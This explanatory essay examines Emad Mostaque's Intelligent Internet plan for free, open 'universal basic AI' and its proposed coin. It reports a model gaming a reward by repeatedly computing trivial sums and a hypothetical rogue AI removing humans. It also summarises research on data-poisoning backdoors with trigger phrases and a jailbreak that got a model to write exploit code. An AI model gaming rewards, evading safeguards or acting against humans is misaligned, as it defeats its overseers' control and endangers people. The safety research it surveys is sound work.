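# Intelligent Internet's plan for universal basic AI

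## What is Intelligent Internet, and what does it promise?

Intelligent Internet is a British company that Emad Mostaque founded in 2024, after he left Stability AI. It promises to give every person a free AI assistant that they own, and to give every nation AI that no outside company can switch off. The company puts health and education first, and Mostaque hopes to cover the cost with a new digital currency. In 2026, the currency and the guarantee of free AI were both still plans.

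Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, is best known for Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Stability AI released in 2022. Anyone could download it and run it on their own machine, and by Mostaque's count Stability's models reached about 300 million downloads. He told Liron Shapira in a 2026 podcast interview, *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, that his interest in AI began with his son's autism. He assembled a small team to search the literature for existing drugs that might help. In 2020 he started a similar project on COVID-19, but most of the AI labs that had promised him their models never delivered, and he concluded that such models needed open equivalents.

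Stability AI was less successful as a business than as a laboratory, and Mostaque resigned on 23 March 2024 (the date given in IQ.wiki's *Emad Mostaque*). He has explained the move in two ways. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, a December 2024 podcast interview with Nathan Labenz, he talked mostly about money. He said he could not see how a company could survive by selling access to models when Google charged a few cents for a million tokens (fragments of words) and Apple's assistant would be free. He told Shapira that he had foreseen AI running courts, schools and clinics, with the wrong incentives behind it. The two explanations are compatible, and his new company faces a similar commercial problem, since it has to work out how to give AI away and still pay for the computers.

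He first named the venture after the economist Thomas Schelling, whose "Schelling points" are choices that people converge on without talking to each other, because he wanted to create datasets that everyone would treat as the standard. The legal entity is now L42 Ltd, a private company under English and Welsh law that trades as Intelligent Internet. CorpSignals' *L42 Ltd*, a page that republishes company-register data and warns that its figures may be inaccurate, gives an incorporation date of 14 April 2024, one director, 15 employees and current assets of £263,331. It also lists a single owner with at least 75%, although the company's programme is shared ownership. In December 2024 Mostaque put the team at about 26 (he may have been counting contractors or staff abroad) and said the company had not yet held a proper funding round. He said the full plan would need hundreds of millions or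 billions of dollars in capital.

### The founding texts

Mostaque set out the idea in stages. In his 2024 essay "How to think about AI", he distinguished AI that replaces people from AI that increases what they can do. In a primer late that year, he described the end state, in which everyone has AI that represents them, and the computers this would require. He left the details of the currency for later.

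Three more texts came out in July 2025. *Symbioism* is a manifesto on how humans and AI should develop together. The Master Plan sets out the strategy in four steps, and the whitepaper gives a technical design for them. IQ.wiki's *Intelligent Internet* dates the Master Plan and the whitepaper to 24 July, and Mostaque's book *The Last Economy* to 22 August. In the book he argues that cheap machine intelligence will soon make human mental work economically worthless; the announcement in Intelligent Internet's *The Blog* puts this "in the next thousand days or so". That September, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, he proposed a remedy of collectively owned AI infrastructure funded by a cryptocurrency.

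The four steps are the company's theory of change, the chain by which it expects its work to produce its goal. Mostaque, in *Master Plan (open source, not so secret 🤷🏾)*, gives them in this order:

1. Create a "Bitcoin for the Intelligence Age", a currency whose coins come into existence only as receipts for useful AI work.
2. Use that currency to give every human AI that they own and command.
3. Connect these people and their AI agents through a shared protocol, Common Ground, so that they can coordinate without asking anyone's permission.
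4. Base all of it on open datasets of human knowledge that anyone can audit.

The steps form a loop in which useful work creates coins, the coins pay for more computing, and the computing does more useful work. If nobody wants the coins, the free AI in step 2 loses its funding. Mostaque himself raises the objections that governance cannot scale, that people will game the agents, and that the incumbents are too strong. He replies that sceptics once said the same about private rockets and electric cars, which is a reason not to dismiss the plan out of hand but doesn't answer any of the three objections.

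### Universal basic AI and what "sovereign" means

Universal basic AI is Mostaque's name for a baseline of AI help that everyone gets free. Mostaque's *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper* gives the details and calls it Universal AI. Each person may create only one account, which consists of a cryptographic login key. The account comes with one II-Agent, an open-source assistant that can plan and carry out tasks, and a daily quota of free inference, the computing a trained model needs to answer requests. A designated operator in each jurisdiction would have to honour the quota.

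Use beyond the baseline costs money. "You pay more for more", Mostaque told Labenz, and he saw nothing wrong with that. He doesn't want to ban commercial AI, and an II-Agent may use another company's paid model if its owner allows it. Basic use requires no identity check, which protects privacy. But a free quota gives people a reason to open several accounts, so it matters a lot how the system would enforce the limit of one per person.

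Mostaque's case for giving people AI rather than relying on a universal basic income is political. He predicts that the owners of AI infrastructure will be strong enough to resist the taxes that a generous income would need, so people would receive "not a liberating dividend, but a subsistence level pacification tool" (*The Last Economy*, quoted in glia.ca's *Universal Basic Income is an opportunity for the end of Oligarchic Inequity*, 2025). Giving them AI would provide a productive asset that doesn't depend on annual government budgets.

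Mostaque also expects almost all mental work to become economically irrelevant within a couple of years, which could leave a person with an excellent free AI assistant but no money for food or rent. He seems to accept this. When Shapira asked whether the coins might serve as a basic income, Mostaque said that they could, and that the book contains such a proposal, but that it would come later.

"Sovereign" means, roughly, that nobody else can take the AI away. For a person, this means holding the only key to the account, keeping private data on their own device, and having an agent whose code they can inspect and run themselves. In 2024, Mostaque worried that a company might decide someone had broken its rules and shut off their AI. For a nation, sovereignty means having computers on its own soil, control over where its citizens' data is stored, and a say over what the models learn. Mostaque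 gives the example that the people of India should decide which data goes into the AI that teaches in India.

Both have limits. An II-Agent that calls a commercial model depends on that model's owner throughout the task. A nation could set local rules, but changing the common ledger underneath would require a global vote.

Sovereignty also depends on how much of a model is public. If a model has open weights, its developer has published the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter it. If it also has open data, the developer has published the training material, so outsiders can check what the model learned from. Many models have only open weights. Mostaque cited Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek, which he admired but never expected to come with their datasets. For medicine and teaching, he wants both open weights and open data, under licences that let anyone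 reuse the work. As an exception, the whitepaper allows contributors of privacy-sensitive data to keep it encrypted and publish only a digital fingerprint, while automated checkers test the data for duplicates and contamination. A hospital could hardly contribute patient records otherwise, but the public would have to trust the checkers for those datasets.

### Why health and education come first

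In the December 2024 interview Mostaque divided AI into three kinds:

| Kind | Who supplies it | Price he expected |
|---|---|---|
| AI "for living": health, education, government and other regulated fields | Intelligent Internet, with open models and open data | Free, he hoped |
| Personal assistants | Apple, Google, Tencent | Free |
| Expert systems for the hardest problems | OpenAI, Anthropic and similar labs | Expensive |

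Labenz said the big labs were already cutting prices and giving a lot away. Mostaque agreed but said the gap was in regulated fields. In his view, Apple and Google wanted to run people's personal lives but probably didn't want to be their doctors, and the leading labs were racing each other towards more general intelligence. He had seen nobody deliberately assembling open models for clinics and schools. He also thought the job was finite, because the facts a Mexican medical model needs are in Mexico's medical textbooks, and once someone has collected and cleaned them, they need only occasional updates.

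His most frequent example was cancer. He said that half of his listeners would get it and that a diagnosis takes away people's sense of control over their lives. He described feeling a similar loss of control when his son was diagnosed. He wants every patient to have an AI companion that speaks their language, is available at any hour, knows the latest research and can help them work out how to talk to their family.

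He wants every child to have a personal tutor that serves the child's interests, not an advertiser's. To support this, he cited the "two sigma" effect, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom's finding that pupils with individual tutors did far better than pupils in ordinary classes. Bloom's tutors were human, so the finding doesn't show whether software can tutor as well.

### Were the models of 2024 already good enough?

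The plan rests on Mostaque's claim, made in December 2024, that existing models were "good enough, full stop" to transform the world, provided that someone organised the data correctly. He distinguished cooks, who follow recipes, from chefs, who invent them, and argued that most useful work is cooking. A nurse applying a treatment guideline or a teacher explaining fractions rarely needs to come up with anything new. By late 2024 models could take in a whole handbook at once and operate other software, so he argued that they could follow such instructions reliably. In his view, most people would never need the more inventive models that labs might go on to train. In medicine he even preferred a robust, predictable model to the newest one.

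Mostaque estimated that about $50 of hardware would soon be enough to run a model as capable as the original GPT-4 anywhere in the world, offline, on a chip that draws 5 watts. Labenz calculated that, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run it continuously would cost about two and a half cents a day, or under $10 a year.

Mostaque told Shapira in 2026 that the price per token was falling between tenfold and a hundredfold a year, and that his company had trained a medical model small enough to run on a fifteen-year-old computer. Both claims come from a founder making the case for his own plan. If they are roughly right, and some fixed level of ability is enough, giving it to everyone would now cost far less than when he made the argument.

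It is harder to say whether any fixed level is enough, and recent progress at the frontier weakens Mostaque's case. In 2024 he saw diminishing returns to larger models and said nobody had shown that AI could get past PhD level. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A 2024 model can still explain fractions as well as it ever did, but the gap between the free baseline and what money can buy has widened. That gap matters in medicine, because some patients have symptoms that don't fit any standard pattern. Mostaque's "full stop" is also hard to reconcile with what he told Shapira in 2026, that Anthropic's Claude had become competent "for the first time" only a few months earlier.

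In the same conversation he offered a version of the argument that is probably better. He said that a Qwen model small enough to run on modest hardware now matched the best models of the previous summer. If that pattern holds, the free baseline can keep improving, about a year behind the best models, and the argument doesn't depend on any one year's models being sufficient.

The hardware layout he described in 2024 followed from the same reasoning. National "hypernodes", each with a few thousand high-end AI chips, would maintain a country's datasets. Hospitals and similar institutions would run smaller clusters, of perhaps 128 to 256 chips, to adapt models to their own work. Personal assistants would run on ordinary phones and laptops. A single organisation would train the base models for everyone, since few countries could afford to train their own.

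### How the aims shifted in 2026

When Mostaque summarized the company for Shapira in 2026, he began with government. The product closest to release was SAGE, a system of AI agents that would advise policymakers on new technology. It would be free to every government and open-source by September. He then described "state champions", local companies that would supply free AI and whose shares would belong to every citizen of the state. He put the currency last, though it is step 1 of the Master Plan, and said of it, "Who knows if we'll get there with the time that we have".

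He is in a hurry because he puts the chance that AI leads to human catastrophe at 50%. He thought it would be hard to get that below 30 or 40% even if everyone adopted his plan.

Mostaque now also wants the state champions to be among the biggest customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, buying AI from them to provide the universal baseline, partly in the hope of influencing how those companies behave. Bulk buying might well give citizens better AI sooner, but some of the free AI would then run on closed models that their owners could withdraw, a dependence that "sovereign" AI was supposed to rule out.

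The company has also widened its focus. Mostaque told Shapira that he had decided to leave media to others and build AI for the public. Yet the newest announcements on Intelligent Internet's blog include Factory, a tool that turns a one-sentence idea into a short film, and Logos, a reasoning system whose early results are in theoretical physics. The *Intelligent Internet* listing on G2, a software directory, also includes "Humanoids as a Service" and engineers who install AI inside organisations, though the recent headlines on the company's blog mention no robots.

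## Why does it oppose closed AI, and does openness make AI safer?

Mostaque makes two arguments that are easy to confuse. He argues that closed AI, which people can use only through its owner's service, gives a few companies too much power over everyone else, and that AI built on open data would be safer. The power argument is fairly strong, and events in June 2026 strengthened it. The safety argument is perhaps half right, because choosing training data carefully keeps some dangerous knowledge out of a model, but publishing the finished model also removes several ways of fixing it later.

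### The case against closed AI

In the whitepaper, Mostaque describes a paradox in which AI gets cheaper to run every quarter while access to AI that people can trust narrows. He blames centralization, opacity and fragility. Most requests to AI models pass through a handful of cloud providers, so one outage or policy change can stall whole industries. Outsiders can't see a closed model's training data or its reward signals (the scores that steer its behaviour during training), so bias and sabotage can stay hidden. Online services depend on each other so tightly that a network fault, a regional block or a court order can break the whole chain.

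Centralization is the least controversial of these. The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) independently makes a similar complaint in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*. She argues that one firm trains the model, owns the machines it runs on and rewrites the rules whenever it likes, while users can't take months of conversations to a rival. Mostaque's idea of ownership also needs her point that if an agent's maker wrote its permissions and can revise them, the maker still controls the agent, even when it runs on the user's own laptop.

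The complaint about opacity also applies to most open-weight models, because their training data is usually secret. So Mostaque's main objection is to undisclosed data. Open-weight models have become better and easier to get, so the claim that "access is narrowing" is true only if "trustworthy" means that the data is public.

The whitepaper also describes two bad futures. In the "Great Race", companies and nations compete to build one dominant AI, and a handful of them end up controlling it. In "Gradual Disempowerment", people give up their agency for comfort. Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the second idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), though comfort is a small part of their account. They argue that states and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Once AI can fill those roles, that need fades, and competition pushes every institution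 to keep replacing people. This could happen even if no AI disobeyed its operator.

Openness wouldn't obviously prevent either future. Mostaque argues that a good open stack makes switching easy, which gives everyone less reason to race towards closed AI. But the leading labs kept racing while strong open-weight models were available. As for disempowerment, giving citizens a free assistant wouldn't make a state need their labour again. If the plan has an answer to Kulveit and colleagues, it's probably the proposal that citizens own shares in the companies supplying the AI, and that proposal doesn't depend on open weights.

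### Free AI that someone else owns

Companies already give more than a billion people free access to capable AI. Mostaque's case for another free service is mainly about who owns the AI, whether anyone can look inside it, and who can take it away, rather than about price.

He worries about who owns AI because owners have to optimise for revenue. Google and Facebook depend on advertising, which he told The Cognitive Revolution is "effectively manipulation", and a patient assistant that talks like a friend could manipulate people far better than a banner ad. He expects some children's first love to be an AI. He borrows the "revenue-evil curve" from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, which holds that shared infrastructure works best when nobody is excluded, but the need for revenue tempts its operator to restrict access or work against its users. For example,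 a health assistant might end up serving an insurer or a drug company.

Labenz had seen something similar as an advertiser on Facebook, where the system seemed to raise what he paid until his margins were roughly zero.

The argument is plausible, but it doesn't fully support Mostaque's conclusion. A company funded by subscriptions has different incentives, such as keeping people talking. His own operators would also need revenue, from selling coins and charging for extra use, so they would fall somewhere on Buterin's curve too. Running the agent on your own machine removes the advertiser from the conversation, but not any bias the model learned in training.

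He now has a very good example of access being withdrawn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. Before the order, US export controls had mainly targeted chips and other hardware, according to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*.

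The suspension was fairly mild. It lasted 19 days, Anthropic's other models kept working, and few people can have come to depend on a model that was three days old. A government imposed it, whereas Mostaque had mostly worried about companies. Still, a hospital that had built its service on Fable would have had to switch models overnight, while a hospital in Mexico with model weights on its own computers would have been unaffected. At a 2026 event on sovereign AI held in New York by the AI Alliance, a group of 205 organisations, Kaushik Bhatta cited the suspension as a reason for institutions to own their AI infrastructure. The suspension is equally a reason to doubt Mostaque's newer idea of buying the universal baseline from OpenAI and Anthropic.

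He also expects free users to get the weaker models. In a May 2026 podcast, *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)* (2026), he predicted that the labs would keep their more creative models for themselves. Some evidence supports this. Stanger notes that in April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to only about 50 vetted partners. She thinks this may have been the responsible choice, but objects that one private firm made it with no public process. An open alternative wouldn't give anyone that model either, and at best would limit how much people lose by not having it.

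### Doom, and why he gave up on a pause

Mostaque's 50% estimate of doom is a judgment for which he offers no calculation. In 2024 he said it covered an indefinite period, which makes it almost impossible to check, and added that the odds might be worse without AI. By 2026 he had a main scenario, telling Shapira that a capable AI might spread itself and decide that it could only prevent a rival AI by getting rid of all humans. He also worries about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. He said he might lower his estimate if a model came out that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, couldn't break.

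He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments because he wanted six months' rest and, above all, a public discussion that wasn't happening. By December 2024 he thought it was too late for a pause, because the world's biggest companies had become AI companies, governments were competing, and no country could risk falling behind. In 2026 he told Shapira that a treaty with an off switch would be valuable, but that "no one's gonna do it".

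Mostaque instead proposes giving everyone an agent, with somewhat different training across agents, so that a rogue AI would have to overcome the computing power of the whole network, much as an attacker on Bitcoin has to. When Shapira asked why a superintelligent AI couldn't simply know how to take over, Mostaque conceded that extinction would still be possible.

The Bitcoin analogy seems weak here. Bitcoin's protocol is designed so that rewriting the ledger takes a majority of the network's computing power, but an AI wouldn't need a majority to release a pathogen or break into a power grid.

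### Does clean data make a safe model?

"You are what you eat", Mostaque told The Cognitive Revolution, and his safety argument is more or less an expansion of that:

1. A model's behaviour comes from its training data.
2. If the data is open and carefully chosen, outsiders can find what is false or dangerous and get it removed.
3. AI built on such data is therefore less likely to do harm, which matters most where it makes decisions about people.

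For step 1, he points out that models with quite different designs perform about equally well when trained on the same data. That is evidence more about what models can do than about how they behave, and one of his own examples counts against him. He told Shapira that OpenAI had rewarded a model for using its calculator, and that the model then kept quietly working out one plus one. The reward caused that behavior, so nobody could have found the fault by reading the training documents.

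Step 2 has a precedent in Stability AI's own history. LAION, a non-profit, had published the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and Mostaque recalls people looking through it and finding things nobody wanted there. The worst discovery came in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in the collection. Outsiders couldn't have found them in a closed dataset. But by then Stable Diffusion had been out for well over a year, and millions of people already had copies.

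Deliberate sabotage is harder to spot. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 planted documents were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the planted documents were of ordinary length, a reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents from that data would have had less than a 2% chance of finding one.

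Mostaque lists data poisoning among the threats in the whitepaper. His defences include human spot-checks and a permanent fingerprint of each dataset on the ledger, which would expose later tampering but not poison that was there from the start. An automated filter would probably catch gibberish, but a few hundred medical documents with a subtly wrong dose would be much harder to detect. Drawing on known textbooks instead of the open web should help a lot, since an attacker can't easily slip pages into a textbook.

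Inspecting training data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed one model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, though no human reader could have seen any sign of owls in the data. The effect depended on both models starting from the same base model, but Mostaque wants everyone to share a common one. Text written by other models is also hard to avoid. Labenz recounted that researchers at the Allen Institute, a non-profit lab, couldn't do the later stages of training without samples from GPT-4 or something similar.

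Step 3 has better support. Mostaque advises leaving nuclear or biological weapons out of the dataset if you don't want a model to learn about them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which automated filters had removed text that might help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood.

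This is the best evidence for his position, because it shows a protection that works even when an attacker has the weights. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Mostaque partly anticipated this in 2024. He thought few people would load a model with weapons material, but admitted that an agent roaming an internet "full of rubbish" was a different case. An II-Agent searches the web, so it belongs in that second case. Filtering also looks less useful against cyberattacks, since finding a software flaw to fix takes the same skill as finding one to exploit.

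Mostaque went much further in the Master Plan, where he promised that the AIs teaching children would be "aligned with our highest values, because that is their source code". Nothing in this research supports a claim that strong. He was more careful when he told Shapira that transparency makes an AI less likely to go rogue, "but it could go rogue".

### A rule for regulated fields

Based on this argument, Mostaque proposes one law, which would require transparent data for any AI that takes part in decisions in a regulated industry, such as medicine or banking. He doesn't insist that the model itself be interpretable, and he accepts that nobody really knows what goes on inside one.

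That leaves a gap where he most wants the rule. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, points out that the law requires an explanation for some decisions, such as those on mortgages, and that current models are too opaque to be used for them. A bank that published all of its model's training data still couldn't explain the model's decision to a rejected applicant. Data transparency would help regulators check whether a whole system has learned from bad or one-sided material, which they would surely also want to know.

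He rejects most other regulation on the grounds that it would make countries less competitive. That was his objection to liability rules for developers and to Labenz's idea of a speed limit on how much AI any organisation may run. A disclosure rule has drawbacks too, because it would expose trade secrets and invite copyright suits. Getty Images had already sued Stability AI over training images. His objection may not apply to his own rule, because the rule covers only fields where a regulator already controls entry, and a hospital, for example, can't move abroad to avoid it.

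Mostaque supports open AI but makes an exception for speech. He wants heavy regulation of AI voices because a copy of the voice you trust most could talk you into nearly anything, and children have no defence against it. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his team had built a state-of-the-art speech model and withheld it as too dangerous.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. Anyone with a copy can train the safeguards out, and nobody can monitor how they use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists these as the main risks of open-weight models, alongside benefits for research and for people with few resources.

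The Fable affair shows that a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the power to make every user adopt a fix. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards and got it to point out software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but also refused more harmless coding requests. Within three weeks every user had the repaired version. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone who wanted the old behaviour could have kept the old copy and run it without the classifier.

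The same episode also gives the other side some support, because Anthropic found that weaker models already on the market, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Holding back one model achieves little if others can do the same thing, so a release should be judged by how much it adds to what attackers already have.

Some of Mostaque's own beliefs make open release look more dangerous than most of his critics would claim. He told Shapira that superintelligence needs no more computing power than the world already has, and that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, properly tuned and combined with others, is about all a runaway AI would need. He said the danger is "a file that you can just take and copy". In 2024 he was more worried about decentralized systems than about the big labs running away. If he is right, publishing strong agents and models for everyone is a large part of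 the danger. He answers that the race is on regardless and somebody should build the benign version, but this doesn't show that openness is safe.

Most people who study the question now seem to want something between fully open and fully closed AI. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight policy, found large differences in safety practice between developers and no common standard for when to release a model openly. It proposes release in tiers, with more openness where a developer has assessed the risks and demonstrated safety. Stanger argues that a very powerful system can't be open to everyone, let everyone use it anonymously and be safe for everyone at once. She would ask people to prove who they are before using the dangerous capabilities and leave the rest open.

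Mostaque ended up near this position in 2024, when he agreed with Labenz that everyday models should be open and that regulators might control access to the most capable ones. The whitepaper also has tiers, but they give more use and shorter queues to people who prove they are unique individuals. It doesn't require that proof for access to anything dangerous.

### Whose agent, and safe for whom?

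Openness is meant to serve a larger goal. *Symbioism*, on Intelligent Internet's blog, opens by describing trust, coordination and verifiable truth as the new scarce goods, now that machines can produce intellectual work at almost no cost. Mostaque calls the goal agency, and says AI should help individuals, communities and societies do what they want, so long as they don't get in the way of others. When Labenz pressed him to be specific, he suggested starting with children, who have the least agency, and judging an AI by whether it helps them fulfil their potential.

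The manifesto sets three tests for whether an arrangement is legitimate, which Mostaque repeats in the whitepaper: openness (no isolation), flow (no stagnation) and resilience (breaking the rules should be self-defeating). These tests suit a network better than an assistant. You could apply them to a ledger or a voting system, but they give little help when an agent's owner asks it to write a cruel letter.

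Each II-Agent would learn its owner's reading level, needs and ethical preferences, but the same core safety rules would apply to everyone. This division is reasonable and resembles what the commercial labs do. But the whitepaper doesn't list the core rules, and Mostaque says there that the project doesn't aim to "settle every alignment debate". The rules have to settle some of those debates, because an agent can follow its owner's preferences perfectly and still harm other people. It could help a fraudster commit fraud or, in a more ordinary case, negotiate tirelessly for a landlord against a tenant who has a weaker agent.

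Mostaque acknowledged the danger to The Cognitive Revolution, saying he sees no real difference between a human bad actor and an AI one that can direct people and other AIs. With millions of each, he said, what matters is how many are bad and how much damage they can set off. He hopes that everyone else's agents will protect them. This could work well against scam calls, where the victim's agent can listen in and object. It would do little against someone making a pathogen, who doesn't have to get past anyone's agent.

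Enforcement would also be uneven. Under the whitepaper's design, the network would record anonymized signs of misuse, such as attempts to write malicious code, and AI overseers could downgrade or throttle agents that repeatedly make forbidden requests. This would restrain people who use the shared computers, but someone who runs open code and open weights at home could delete the rules. People who depend on the free quota because they have no powerful machine of their own could see their AI cut back if an overseer decided they had broken the rules, which is close to what Mostaque feared in 2024 that companies would do.

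## How would free AI be paid for, delivered and governed?

In his July 2025 whitepaper, Mostaque proposes that buyers of a digital coin pay for everyone's free AI. Approved operators would earn new coins by running AI for the public, then sell them to buy more computers. Modest use of the AI looks affordable, at perhaps a dollar or two per person per year. The coin is the weak part of the plan, because operators can earn it for almost any work that passes a test, and because the funding stops if nobody wants to hold it. By May 2026, Mostaque planned to raise money by selling shares in the operators.

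### From useful work to new coins

The operators are the National Champions. Each would run a large cluster of computers for one jurisdiction, serve its citizens' free quota and help to keep the ledger, the shared record of who owns which coins. The ledger software starts as a copy of Bitcoin's. In Bitcoin, computers compete to add to the record by burning electricity on guesses. Mostaque replaces that with a vote among the Champions and a rule he calls Proof-of-Benefit:

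1. A Champion does one of four kinds of work: answering people's requests, training a public model, cleaning a dataset, or coordinating agents on a larger task.
2. Software scores the work and issues a receipt. It records the kind of work, the score, the time, the Champion's identity and a fingerprint of the inputs and outputs (a short code that would change if anyone altered them).
3. The Champions take turns to propose a block, which is a batch of transactions for the ledger. Every block must contain exactly one receipt.
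4. The others check that the score is high enough and sample the data behind the receipt to make sure it exists. The block becomes final once Champions with two-thirds of the total stake have signed it. A stake is the deposit a Champion puts up and can lose for cheating.
5. The block creates new Foundation Coins, 50 at first. A share goes to a common treasury and the rest, presumably, to the Champion that did the work.
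6. The Champion sells or spends its coins to get more computing. The treasury destroys some of its coins and gives out the others as grants for datasets, training and equipment.

Mostaque says every coin is "collateralized by a verifiable slice of cognition", but the reward is fixed, so a receipt that barely passes earns as much as one for a thousand times the work. With a block every five minutes, the network would pay for only 288 receipts a day worldwide. Unless each receipt bundled a vast number of requests, nearly all useful work would earn nothing.

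The whitepaper also has no rule for which receipt a proposer should choose. If each of twelve Champions chose its own, they would split the coins equally, no matter how much work each had done. Mostaque told The Cognitive Revolution in September 2025 that "the more they stack, the more coins they mine", referring to AI chips. Bitcoin works roughly that way, but it isn't obvious that his own design would.

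Mostaque calls this ledger the Foundation layer and adds two more layers around it. The Culture layer consists of national networks, where each Champion can apply local data rules and charge fees in a local currency called Culture Credits. Each currency must be backed by a reserve of Foundation Coins. The Personal layer is the user's own phone or computer, where the II-Agent runs. Anyone with a phone could use the dataset fingerprints on the ledger, and similar ones for models, to check whether their copy is genuine.

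### The coin schedule

Mostaque caps the supply at 21 million coins, the same as Bitcoin. The reward starts at 50 coins a block and halves every 210,000 blocks:

50 × 210,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 21 million

This schedule is the same as Bitcoin's when counted in blocks. Mostaque says his coin halves twice as fast, which can only be true in calendar time. Bitcoin aims for a block every ten minutes and halves about every four years, so Foundation Coin would need a block about every five minutes to halve about every two years. If he instead halved the reward after half as many blocks, only 10.5 million coins would ever exist.

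He also says that slightly more than 99% of the coins would be issued about twelve years after launch. Issuing 99% takes about 1.41 million blocks, so meeting that date would require a block roughly every four and a half minutes. At five minutes per block, it would take more than thirteen years. The whitepaper doesn't set a block time, so any date is provisional.

The speed at which coins are issued matters more for funding. Half of all coins would be issued in the first two years, and after twelve years each new block would create less than one coin. For Champions to keep earning the same amount from new coins, the price would have to double every two years, or rise 64-fold over the twelve. Transaction fees might replace some of the lost income. Mostaque wants the fast schedule so that ownership spreads widely before better hardware widens inequality. But the first coins would go to a dozen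 operators and whoever bought from them early, which seems at least as likely to concentrate ownership.

### Why would anyone buy the coin?

Mostaque told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution in December 2024 that holders could not redeem their coins. The word "collateral" is therefore misleading, since the computing has already happened and the coin gives nobody a claim on it. People would buy the coin because they expected its price to rise, wanted the status, or liked the cause. Mostaque described it as a hedge against AI disrupting the economy, much as some people hold Bitcoin against political disorder.

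In September 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that buyers would be able to send their money to cancer or Alzheimer's research and see the supercomputer it paid for. The whitepaper includes no way to do this. The treasury it describes makes grants, and buyers don't decide where the grants go.

His best argument is about scale. By his figures, the leading AI companies had made about $20 billion that year, while about $160 billion had gone into crypto. Strangers around the world had also built an enormous amount of computing capacity for Bitcoin with no company in charge. To raise $1 billion in the first year, roughly what he thought the plan needed, the Champions and treasury would have to sell every new coin at an average of about $190, which isn't absurd by crypto standards.

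But helping cancer patients wouldn't make a coin valuable, because patients could use the free assistant without buying one. Bitcoin became valuable without doing anything for them. The plan needs many people who want both to support the cause and to speculate, since anyone who wants only one of these can donate or buy Bitcoin instead.

Mostaque seems to have become less sure of it himself. In *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)*, recorded in May 2026, he said he had changed his mind completely over the previous six months. He now wanted to set up each "state champion" as a company valued at $1, sell shares to local people and then to multinationals, and list it on a stock exchange. The company would earn money by passing on AI from OpenAI and others, and by helping local organisations use it.

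Shares at least give their owners a claim on a business's earnings. But in September 2025 he planned to give all the equity to citizens, and if it is sold instead, people without savings would get none. He also said he wanted the champions "100% locally owned", which is hard to reconcile with including multinationals in the second round. He may intend to reserve some shares for every citizen, as he suggested to Shapira. If he doesn't, the plan loses most of its answer to the worry that AI will leave ordinary people with no economic power.

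### One person's account

Suppose a teacher in Bangladesh uses the system as Mostaque designed it. Her phone generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and posts a fingerprint of the public one to the ledger. She doesn't have to give a name or show a passport. When she asks her II-Agent for a lesson plan, it checks whether a model on her phone can handle the request. If not, the agent sends it to Bangladesh's Champion, which checks her daily quota, answers, and tags the job as useful work that could earn coins.

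Once she has used up her quota, the Champion turns down further requests. She could then get more in three ways:

- She could prove that she is a unique person, for instance with a passport check that reveals nothing else about her.
- She could lend the network her device's spare computing power.
- She could connect her own paid account with a commercial AI company.

Nothing in this process could enforce the limit of one account per person. Keys are free to make, and the fingerprint contains no personal data, so the ledger doesn't show when two accounts belong to the same person. Mostaque replies that accounts without proof of personhood stay at the baseline. That doesn't limit how much one person can get, since anyone who opens 1,000 accounts gets 1,000 quotas.

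How much this matters depends on what a quota is worth. Suppose it is 10,000 tokens a day. In *The Founder of Intelligent Internet*, Mostaque put DeepSeek's latest model at 50 cents per million tokens, so a day's quota would be worth half a cent. Nobody would bother to steal that by hand, but a program that opened a million accounts could take $5,000 worth of AI a day. A thief would need about a year to recoup a $2 sign-up fee, so a fee would probably stop most of the theft, but it would also charge poor people to join a free service. Requiring proof of personhood from everyone would work too, but it would shut out people without documents and break the promise of no identity checks.

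The Champions would have little reason to hunt for fake users, because answering them counts as useful work.

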